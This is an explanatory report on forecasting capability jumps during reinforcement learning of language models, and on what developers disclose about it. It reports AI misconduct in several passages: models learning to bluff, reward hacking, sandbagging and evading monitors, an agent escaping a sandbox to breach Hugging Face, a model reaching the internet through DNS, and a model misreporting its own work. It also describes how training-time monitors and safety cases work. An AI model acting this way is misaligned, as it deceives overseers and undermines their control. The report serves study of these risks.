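To see jumps in single skills, engineers would need to sort a fixed set of test problems by skill and difficulty before training, then plot each group's pass rate. They would also need to test more often than every 100 steps, the interval Khatri and colleagues used, to tell a jump from a quick but gradual rise.

Each group of problems also needs enough answers to reveal rare successes. Fifty problems that the model solves 1% of the time, with 16 attempts each, would produce about eight correct answers per test, give or take three, which is enough to notice a large increase. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of the same size would usually produce one correct answer or none, so the engineers would need many more samples.

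Plotting each problem separately would make some curves appear to jump by chance. If a model's true success rate on a problem stays at 50% and each test uses 16 attempts, its measured score will rise by at least 50 percentage points between consecutive tests about once in 290 comparisons. In a run with 74 tests, 100 such problems would produce about 25 false jumps. Retesting the same two checkpoints with new samples would expose most of them, because a real jump should still appear.

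## What changes before the reward does?

During a plateau, a reward curve looks much the same whether or not a jump is coming, so a warning would have to come from another measurement. To tell a useful warning from a coincidence, researchers need to choose a prediction rule in advance and test it on many runs, including runs without a jump.

### How to score a warning

Gunner Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* sets out a method for scoring warning rules. Howe first defines the event, for example as a test score that passes a set value in two consecutive tests. A warning rule may raise one alarm per run. An alarm after the event counts as a lead time of zero, and an event without an alarm is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of event-free runs in which the rule raises an alarm.

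A long lead time is weak evidence that a signal predicts jumps unless the false-alarm rate is also known. Suppose a jump comes at step 5,000 of a 6,000-step run. An alarm that goes off at a random step will come before the jump 83% of the time, and when it does, it will lead by 2,500 steps on average. That would look impressive, but the alarm would be just as likely to go off in a run with no jump.

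The false-alarm rate also has to apply to whole runs, not single measurements. If random noise pushes a quantity over its threshold in 1% of tests, a run with 100 independent tests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

Runs that would never jump are hard to identify, because a run may end before its jump. If a run that ended at step 6,000 would have jumped at step 7,000, an alarm at step 5,500 was right. Howe therefore also built runs in which the capability could not appear.

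### A precursor in small models

Howe's study is a single-author preprint that tested small models trained on text prediction, not reinforcement learning. The capability it studied was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it the first time. Earlier research had found that before transformers develop induction, they develop a simpler component called a previous-token head, which looks back at the token just before the current one. The study used the formation of this head as the warning sign for induction.

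Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty were two-layer models that could learn induction and differed only in their random seed. The other 15 could not learn it, 10 because their training text contained no repetition and 5 because they had only one layer. In the 30 models that could learn induction, it appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

| Measurement | Rank correlation with the time of the event | Median lead time |
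|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head passes a threshold | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |

Both measurements put the runs in nearly the right order, from earliest to latest. The loss did so because it fell as induction appeared, which left almost no time to react, even with a threshold that Howe chose in hindsight. The models' copying also improved slightly before the event, but the timings of the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

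The precursor gave a 300-step window that contained the event in all 15 runs Howe had held back for testing. This is more precise than guessing step 6,500 for every run, which would have required no measurements and never been wrong by more than 900 steps.

The rule raised no false alarms in the 15 blocked runs, but that is a small sample. A rule with a true false-alarm rate of 18% would still raise none in 15 such runs about 5% of the time. The test was also easy, because a model gains little from a previous-token head when the text has no repetition.

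Howe then designed a language in which the head was useful for predicting ordinary text. The rule raised a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs on this language. A stricter rule, which required both the head and some early copying ability at the same test, raised no false alarms in those runs. In 10 runs that did learn induction, it gave a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The gap between alarm and event also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made the gap 2.3 times as long. But across 80 runs, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the event, so if the alarm came at step 5,000, the event would be expected near step 5,900. Howe turned this into a rule, recorded it in a public repository and tested it on five new runs with another learning rate. All five events fell within the predicted range.

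To apply the method to reasoning, researchers would need to know what forms inside a model before it learns a skill such as correcting its own mistakes. They already knew this for induction when the study began. Large developers also rarely have dozens of comparable runs, and even fewer in which they deliberately blocked a capability.

### Detection and early warning

A measurement can recognise a change very well and still be useless for predicting it. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in single language model responses, not training runs. They looked at responses in which the model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches the length limit.

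A simple rule flags a response when it reaches the token limit. This separates looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, but only after the loop has used all the available tokens. The rule scores well on standard accuracy measures because they don't account for when a response is flagged.

De Negri and colleagues instead marked the token where each loop began and counted alarms before and after it separately. Their monitors were linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. They set each alarm threshold on one set of responses so that at most 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm, then kept it fixed for the test. On two of the three models they tested, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop. On the third, the first alarm usually came after the loop had started.

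They also compared every monitor with random alarms. Six simpler measures, including some based on the model's uncertainty, gave warnings only slightly more often than chance. Entropy tends to fall once a model is already repeating itself, so a drop can reveal a loop without predicting it.

### Counting successes before training

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found a measurement that can be made before reinforcement learning begins and predicts whether a model will learn a rare new behaviour. They trained small language models on 9 million text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. In a few puzzles the lock has changed, and the model must give up on the key and use another tool. The key also fails a fifth of the time on normal locks, so one failure does not show that the lock has changed.

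The researchers wrote the training games themselves, so they could make timely switching as rare as they wanted. They then trained the models with GRPO. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle tested, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some of them.

The predictor is the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch. If a single attempt at problem i has a probability qᵢ of switching and winning, and each group contains N attempts, the expected number over the whole run is

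$$S = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - q_i)^N\right]$$

The sum counts a problem again each time the run returns to it. About 10% of runs learned to switch when S was 10, half when it was 35, and 90% when it was 80.

The formula explains why runs with larger groups learned to switch less often. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned to switch with groups of 4, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. Groups of 256 allowed only 400 problems. The lock has changed in about 5% of problems, so at most about 20 groups could contain a successful switch, however many attempts each one included.

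This measurement is taken before the run starts, and it predicts whether the model will learn, not when. The prediction is only a probability. Near S = 35 about half of runs learn, and at S = 80 one in ten still fails. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted these odds to all 400 of their main runs. Changing the learning rate or the optimiser could double or triple the number of successful groups needed, so the 35 figure will not carry over to other setups.

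Their largest model had 85 million parameters, and they could calculate the probability of each action exactly. For a reasoning model, engineers would have to estimate qᵢ by sampling. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, even a rough estimate would require tens of thousands of attempts.

### Will the model learn to bluff?

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) used another measurement from before training to predict whether a model would start making claims it could not support. In one task, the model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. The reward accepts the answer "correct" without a check, so a model that bluffs by calling a buggy function "correct" is always rewarded.

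The prediction compares the average pay of the two answers. Let b be the reward for the unchecked answer, r the reward for a valid counterexample, and p the share of the model's counterexamples that are valid. An honest attempt earns pr on average, so the ratio is

$$\frac{pr}{b}$$

One of the code models had p = 0.735. With r = 1 and b = 0.5, an honest attempt earns 0.735 on average and a bluff earns 0.5, a ratio of 1.47. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so it should favour honest attempts when the ratio is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1.

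The experiments tested this in seven conditions. Four used Datalog, a logic language, and the model had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The proofs were two or three levels deep, and reinforcement learning began either directly or after extra training that raised p. Two conditions used code models. In the seventh, a model solving grade-school mathematics could answer "I don't know" for a guaranteed reward, and this option replaced the bluff.

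| Condition | p before training | Highest ratio at which every run collapsed | Lowest ratio at which every run stayed honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels, extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels, extra training | 0.77 | None collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
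| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

A run counted as collapsed if the model answered honestly on at most 20% of the relevant test problems, and as having stayed honest if the model did so on at least 60%. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. The boundaries are rough because most rest on one or two runs and the gap for the code models is wide.

Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also stayed honest. Training rewards only valid attempts, so p can rise during the run and lift the ratio above 1 before bluffs become dominant. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate but without checking them. They compared nine matched pairs of runs with ratios below 1. Five of the nine checked runs stayed honest, while all nine randomly rewarded runs collapsed.

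For a ratio of 0.92 on three-level Datalog, they predicted before the runs finished that each checked run had a 4–13% chance of staying honest for 160 steps and that every randomly rewarded run would collapse. The results matched, but the test was not demanding, because at those odds all three checked runs would fail 66–88% of the time, and the simple rule that runs with a ratio below 1 fail gives the same forecast. They also predicted that the checked runs would stay more honest than the randomly rewarded ones, which was true from step 60 onwards.

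### When the early curve points the wrong way

An engineer who saw only the first steps of these runs would have misjudged the trend. On two-level Datalog, with ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the share of honest answers fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to 94–98%. In the code models at a ratio of 1.25, it fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

The dip comes from the other half of the problems, where the program is correct. Training quickly reinforces the answer "correct" on these, and the habit spreads to the buggy programs. Once the model handles the correct programs reliably, they no longer push it toward that answer, and the comparison between pr and b determines which way training moves it. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a code model on buggy programs alone, it gave the honest answer on 92% of them by step 10, compared with 26% in the ordinary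 run. But by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy.

An alarm set to go off when honesty fell below 50% would have been false in all four checked runs on two-level Datalog at a ratio of 0.95. Honesty in those runs fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85%. At 0.93, two runs looked alike through step 30, and the one that eventually stayed honest first fell further than the other.

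The ratio predicts a model's behaviour rather than its ability. Before training, the code models could already find valid counterexamples most of the time, and training changed how often they tried. In the Datalog runs that collapsed, the models stopped reporting which statements followed from the rules, but a linear probe fitted before training could still identify those statements from the models' internal activity.

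### A short run as a test

Engineers can also find out what a model is ready to learn by training it briefly. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with 500-step runs on checkpoints of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, from different points before reinforcement learning. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems at the start, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

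They also trained the checkpoints with random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right. A checkpoint from late in pretraining gained about 80 points on average with correct rewards and 4 with random ones. The first checkpoint from the next stage, which used more carefully selected data, gained 27 points on average with random rewards. Mao and colleagues interpret such gains as a sign that the model already has ability it does not fully use.

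But random rewards are an unreliable test. Across twelve checkpoints from that later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 27, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three. Even at the best checkpoint, only four of the eight runs improved greatly.

A short run with correct rewards is easier to interpret, but it can miss a late jump. In the main Manufactoria run, accuracy stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, so a 400-step test would have made the model look unable to learn the task. Mao and colleagues used their runs to compare checkpoints, and they did not report a lead time or false-alarm rate for predicting a longer run. The test might help engineers decide which model to train, but they cannot use it to predict when a change will come during the full run.

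### Warnings of collapse

Two measurements taken during training come closer to providing a real-time warning, but both concern failing runs. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching over several turns. In a series of failed runs, the number of turns per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward collapsed. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening when the count exceeds 1.5 times its usual level.

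This lead time has not been tested as a warning. Verma chose the threshold using the same runs and does not say how often healthy runs cross it. An agent that learns to search more thoroughly would also take more turns, so the rule could give a false alarm when training is going well. The runs also ended in different ways. One became unstable and crashed, another ran out of memory, and a third had learned nothing by about step 250.

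*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* tested entropy more systematically. It fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter code model on worked solutions for different lengths of time, then trained every version with the same 400 steps of GRPO. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Passes through the worked solutions | Entropy before RL | pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
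|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Versions with higher entropy before reinforcement learning generally did better, with a rank correlation of 0.69 over 15 runs. But pass@1 before training had a correlation of −0.75, so low accuracy predicted success slightly better than high entropy did in this experiment. More fine-tuning both raised accuracy and lowered entropy, so it is hard to tell which matters.

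The paper proposes a two-stage alarm that checks entropy before training, then checks how far it has fallen by step 150. The researchers set the cutoffs using the same runs. In one seed, the version with 3.8 passes looked healthier on both checks than the versions with 1.9 and 2.9 passes, yet it did worse than either.

The second check comes too late to warn of the decline in the version with the most fine-tuning. In the same seed, that version's pass@10 peaked at step 50 and had fallen by two-thirds by step 200, while entropy fell over the same period. An alarm at step 150 could make it possible to avoid the remaining steps, but the decline would have already begun.

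A second code model shows how a cutoff can raise a false alarm. After 5.8 passes, the average entropy across its three seeds was 0.185, just above the first model's cutoff of 0.18, and the seeds differed enough that at least one must have been below it. All three still reached a high pass@10. The researchers don't claim that their cutoffs apply to other models.

### Looking inside the model

Measurements of a model's internal activity might show a change before its answers do, but the evidence from text prediction is mixed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints. Abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, and at different times in models that differed only in their random seed. When the researchers copied attention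 patterns from just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, much of the ability appeared early, which indicates that the patterns helped to cause the jump.

The patterns and the ability appeared between the same two checkpoints, so the study found no lead time. But the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a pattern that formed 500 steps before the ability would still have fallen between the same two checkpoints about half the time. Howe also examined Pythia and found that the previous-token head formed one saved checkpoint before the ability to copy.

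Theory suggests that some components may change without warning. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses how a single attention head learns to copy as the amount of training data grows. Copying appears discontinuously and without a precursor in standard attention, whereas fluctuations grow beforehand in a simpler, linear form. The lack of a precursor in standard attention does not necessarily conflict with Howe's result, because the warning there came from a different head than the one that did the copying.

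*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked at internal features of a model that had apparently stopped improving. The researchers continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Switching off a small set of features greatly reduced the model's math accuracy, but adding them to the base model recovered little of the gain. Changes in such features might warn of a jump, but engineers would have to track them through the plateau to see whether they change before accuracy does.

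An internal measure can also jump without any jump in ability. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) trained a model on its own outputs to restore its entropy for reinforcement learning. Entropy jumped between two checkpoints, and the model's answers began to diverge from one another after about 50 tokens instead of 57. Accuracy on two benchmarks stayed stable, so predicting a rise in accuracy from the entropy jump would have been wrong at this stage.

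*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that a probe could predict from the first few tokens of a reasoning trace whether the final answer would be right, even after controlling for difficulty. Engineers could run such a probe on the same problems at every checkpoint and check whether its predicted chance of success rises before accuracy does. However, training changes the model's internal activity, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint might not work at a later one.

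No known published study has tracked probe results, attention patterns or entropy through a reinforcement learning run on reasoning tasks in which accuracy jumped, and measured how well they predicted the jump. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the finer details of what happens within reinforcement learning as largely unexplored.

The Manufactoria puzzles would suit such a test because accuracy on them has already jumped under known conditions. Training with pass/fail rewards alone could provide runs without a jump. The PREPEND puzzles, where partial credit rose but the model never wrote a correct program, could serve as a trap like the one in Howe's second language. Repeating Howe's design of 30 ordinary and 15 blocked runs would take about 52,000 GPU-hours, at three days on 16 GPUs per run. The bouncing-ball problems might need less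 compute, since accuracy on them jumped around step 200.

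## What do developers of the largest models report?

Companies that release their models' weights have published some reinforcement learning results, in which scores mostly rise smoothly. Developers of the largest closed models publish far less. OpenAI paused training at least twice in 2026. In its accounts of the pauses, it cites security incidents and test results but does not name a reward curve or a trace statistic as the trigger.

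### Training curves from 2024 and 2025

In September 2024, OpenAI published a plot for o1, its first reasoning model, in which accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with the compute used for reinforcement learning. The compute axis was logarithmic and had no numbers, so readers could not work out how much training each gain took. Points on a logarithmic axis can also be many training steps apart late in a run. If every step uses the same compute and there is one point per doubling, the last two points of a 10,000-step run are 5,000 steps apart, and a jump between them would look like any other rise.

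Several companies gave more detail in 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot AI plotted training accuracy and response length for Kimi k1.5. The two rose together, but the curves came from a smaller version of the model. Alibaba (Qwen3), the French company Mistral (Magistral) and the Chinese company MiniMax (M1) reported how much their models improved and what they changed during training.

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | Changes during the run |
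|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 70.1% → 85.1% in 170 steps | No manual changes to the settings |
| Magistral Medium | 26.8% → 73.6% | Length limit raised twice, from 16,000 to 24,000 and then 32,000 tokens |
| MiniMax-M1 | About 68% → 80% | Length limit raised in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens |

Qwen3 is the easiest case to interpret, and Alibaba described its improvement during reinforcement learning as consistent. But the model had already learned from worked examples of reasoning, so it didn't start with a long period of near-zero accuracy. Magistral and M1 are harder to interpret because, as with R1-Zero, the length limit changed during the run.

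MiniMax reported that it raised the limit on answer length only after the longest 1% of answers came close to the current maximum and the model's uncertainty about its own text had settled. The length of the longest answers is a trace statistic closely related to the share of truncated answers, which is missing for R1-Zero. MiniMax's engineers could use it during the run to see that the limit was becoming a constraint, but not to predict what the model would be able to do next.

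In 2025, xAI said that Grok 4's performance improved smoothly during training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not appear to have published a complete reward curve with numbered axes for any flagship model, so outsiders cannot check such descriptions or see whether individual skills jumped.

Small steps in a published curve may not reflect jumps in capability. When OpenAI revised some of GPT-6 Astra's scores around its launch, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. The variation comes from the checkpoint, the evaluation run and the scaffold, which is the software around the model.

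### OpenAI's curve for pretraining

The most detailed curve from a closed developer covers pretraining, not reinforcement learning. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, showed how well successive models since GPT-3.5 predict held-out text. It uses log-perplexity, the average prediction error per token, so lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model with a score of x gives the correct token a typical probability of e^(−x).

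| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This forecast is hard to evaluate because almost any new ability in that range would seem to confirm it.

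The same article describes an apparent jump in mathematics. OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year, and it began getting groundbreaking results after switching to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. This is a comparison between different models, so it does not show whether the ability emerged suddenly within a training run.

A more basic weakness of the perplexity curve is that it does not show the largest effect of reinforcement learning so far, the gains from written reasoning. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart and reasoning models arrived in between.

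Changes in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the comparison. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and an average error of 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer splits it into 900 tokens and the total error stays the same, the average becomes 1.00. That shift is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. thezvi notes the concern that OpenAI's plot may not correct for such a change.

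### A trace statistic that rose tenfold

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI run. A model shows evaluation awareness when it writes in its reasoning that it may be taking a test.

The two percentages show a large rise, but it would take measurements at many checkpoints to tell whether it was gradual or sudden. If the rise came in ten equal stages, each would add about 1.9 points. With 500 traces per checkpoint, random sampling alone shifts a rate of 10% by about 1.3 points, so each stage would be barely visible, while a single jump of 18.6 points would be unmistakable.

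A rise in evaluation awareness can distort other measurements. For example, a hypothetical model might misbehave in 10% of traces that do not mention a test and 2% of those that do. If evaluation awareness rises from 2% to 20.6% of traces, measured misbehaviour falls from 9.8% to 8.4%, even though the model still misbehaves just as often when it does not suspect a test.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training cut covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in the company's o3 model. It adds that the model's greater awareness of being tested may have affected these figures.

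Anthropic has reported a sharper change in an experiment on reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. It saw "a sharp increase in all our misalignment evaluations" at exactly the point when its model learned to hack, according to a passage quoted in arngrimr's blog post *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*. By this description, the onset of hacking gave no advance warning of the increase.

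An engineer who saw only the reward curve could mistake the start of reward hacking for progress, because a successful hack earns the same reward as a real solution.

### When traces become harder to read

Counting words works only if the model writes readable text in a language the counter covers. R1-Zero often mixed languages. When Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

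Language mixing can make a model seem to reconsider less often when its behavior hasn't changed. Suppose a model reconsiders 12 times per thousand tokens and writes "wait" each time. If 30% of its text switches to Chinese, the English word count drops to 8.4 per thousand. Counting equivalent words in both languages would fix this, but only if the researchers know which words to look for.

GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be in plain English and still leave out important information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor can less reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to the model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has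 tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decline appears across most output lengths, so shorter traces alone are unlikely to explain it.

In some tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and saw no evidence that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text.

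The decline makes trace statistics ambiguous. If mentions of a test fall from 20% to 10% of traces, the model may suspect tests less often or may mention its suspicions less often. Only the first is a change in awareness. Tracking the same count for longer does not resolve the ambiguity, because the model's tendency to mention its suspicions is changing along with its awareness.

A model's design could increase the amount of computation that its text doesn't show. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation before writing each token. Several safety experts worried mainly about the precedent, fearing that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

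### What prompted the 2026 pauses?

OpenAI gave reasons for each of its main pauses and delays in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| By July | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured |
| July and August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident and evidence of Astra's cyber abilities |
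| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent got past the restrictions on internet access |
| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and more actions beyond its instructions in internal tests |

The first failures were discovered through use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company then built new evaluations from what it had learned before restoring limited access. A curve of scores on the old evaluations could not have shown a failure that none of them tested for.

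In July, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this incident as one reason for the August slowdown. The other reason was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

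That evidence came from testing the model's abilities directly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out critical capabilities after internal evaluations. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold. During one evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI spent the 25 days between the announcements gathering evidence, and Astra may have had the ability throughout, so the gap was not advance warning of a jump.

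The August account also mentions "rapid progress in our internal research" and signals from upcoming models. OpenAI does not say what those signals were, but they could include training curves. Its staff may therefore watch such curves closely, even though the company publicly justified the pauses with other evidence.

The September pause followed an incident during training in which a model exploited a misconfigured DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause was for safety and security work.

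In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra because it was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes continued a task without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model for further reinforcement learning. Testing checkpoints saved during the earlier run could show whether the dishonesty increased gradually or at one point, which would help OpenAI decide where to restart.

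### Catching an action and predicting an ability

OpenAI's monitoring comes closest to a working alarm during training. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

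When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. Business Today reports that this was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That lead time is useful for stopping an attack, but the system responds to what agents are already doing, so they must already be able to escape when it raises the alert. A replay of one known incident also cannot establish how often the system raises false alarms.

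### Testing checkpoints during training

Before these incidents, developers had promised to test models during training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the policies it compared typically called for evaluations during training as well as before and after release. Testing during training can detect a new ability earlier than testing the finished model. How much earlier depends on how closely the tested checkpoints are spaced.

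OpenAI has since proposed stricter rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use similar documents, though OpenAI describes their standard as an aspiration.

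The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises the guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, set thresholds that block further progress, and use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own sandboxes and find the gaps. This last test is a more direct measure of a model's current abilities than the reward.

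The guidelines also advise against showing a model's reasoning to the automated graders that score its work. If a grader penalised every mention of cheating, training could teach the model to keep cheating without mentioning it. Any trace statistic that became part of the reward would become unreliable in the same way. For example, training could move the count of "wait" to whatever level earned the most reward without changing how often the model checked its work.

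By 18 November, OpenAI was evaluating monitorability during training and requiring a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Repeated measurements could show, during a run, whether readability declines steadily or drops at a particular point, and whether monitors are becoming less reliable.

Outside researchers may soon see some of this material. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to sampled checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records. A timing analysis would need these materials, with checkpoints close enough together, but METR's work may not cover jumps in ability.

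Apollo Research will also receive training checkpoints and plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs and plans to publish some of its findings.
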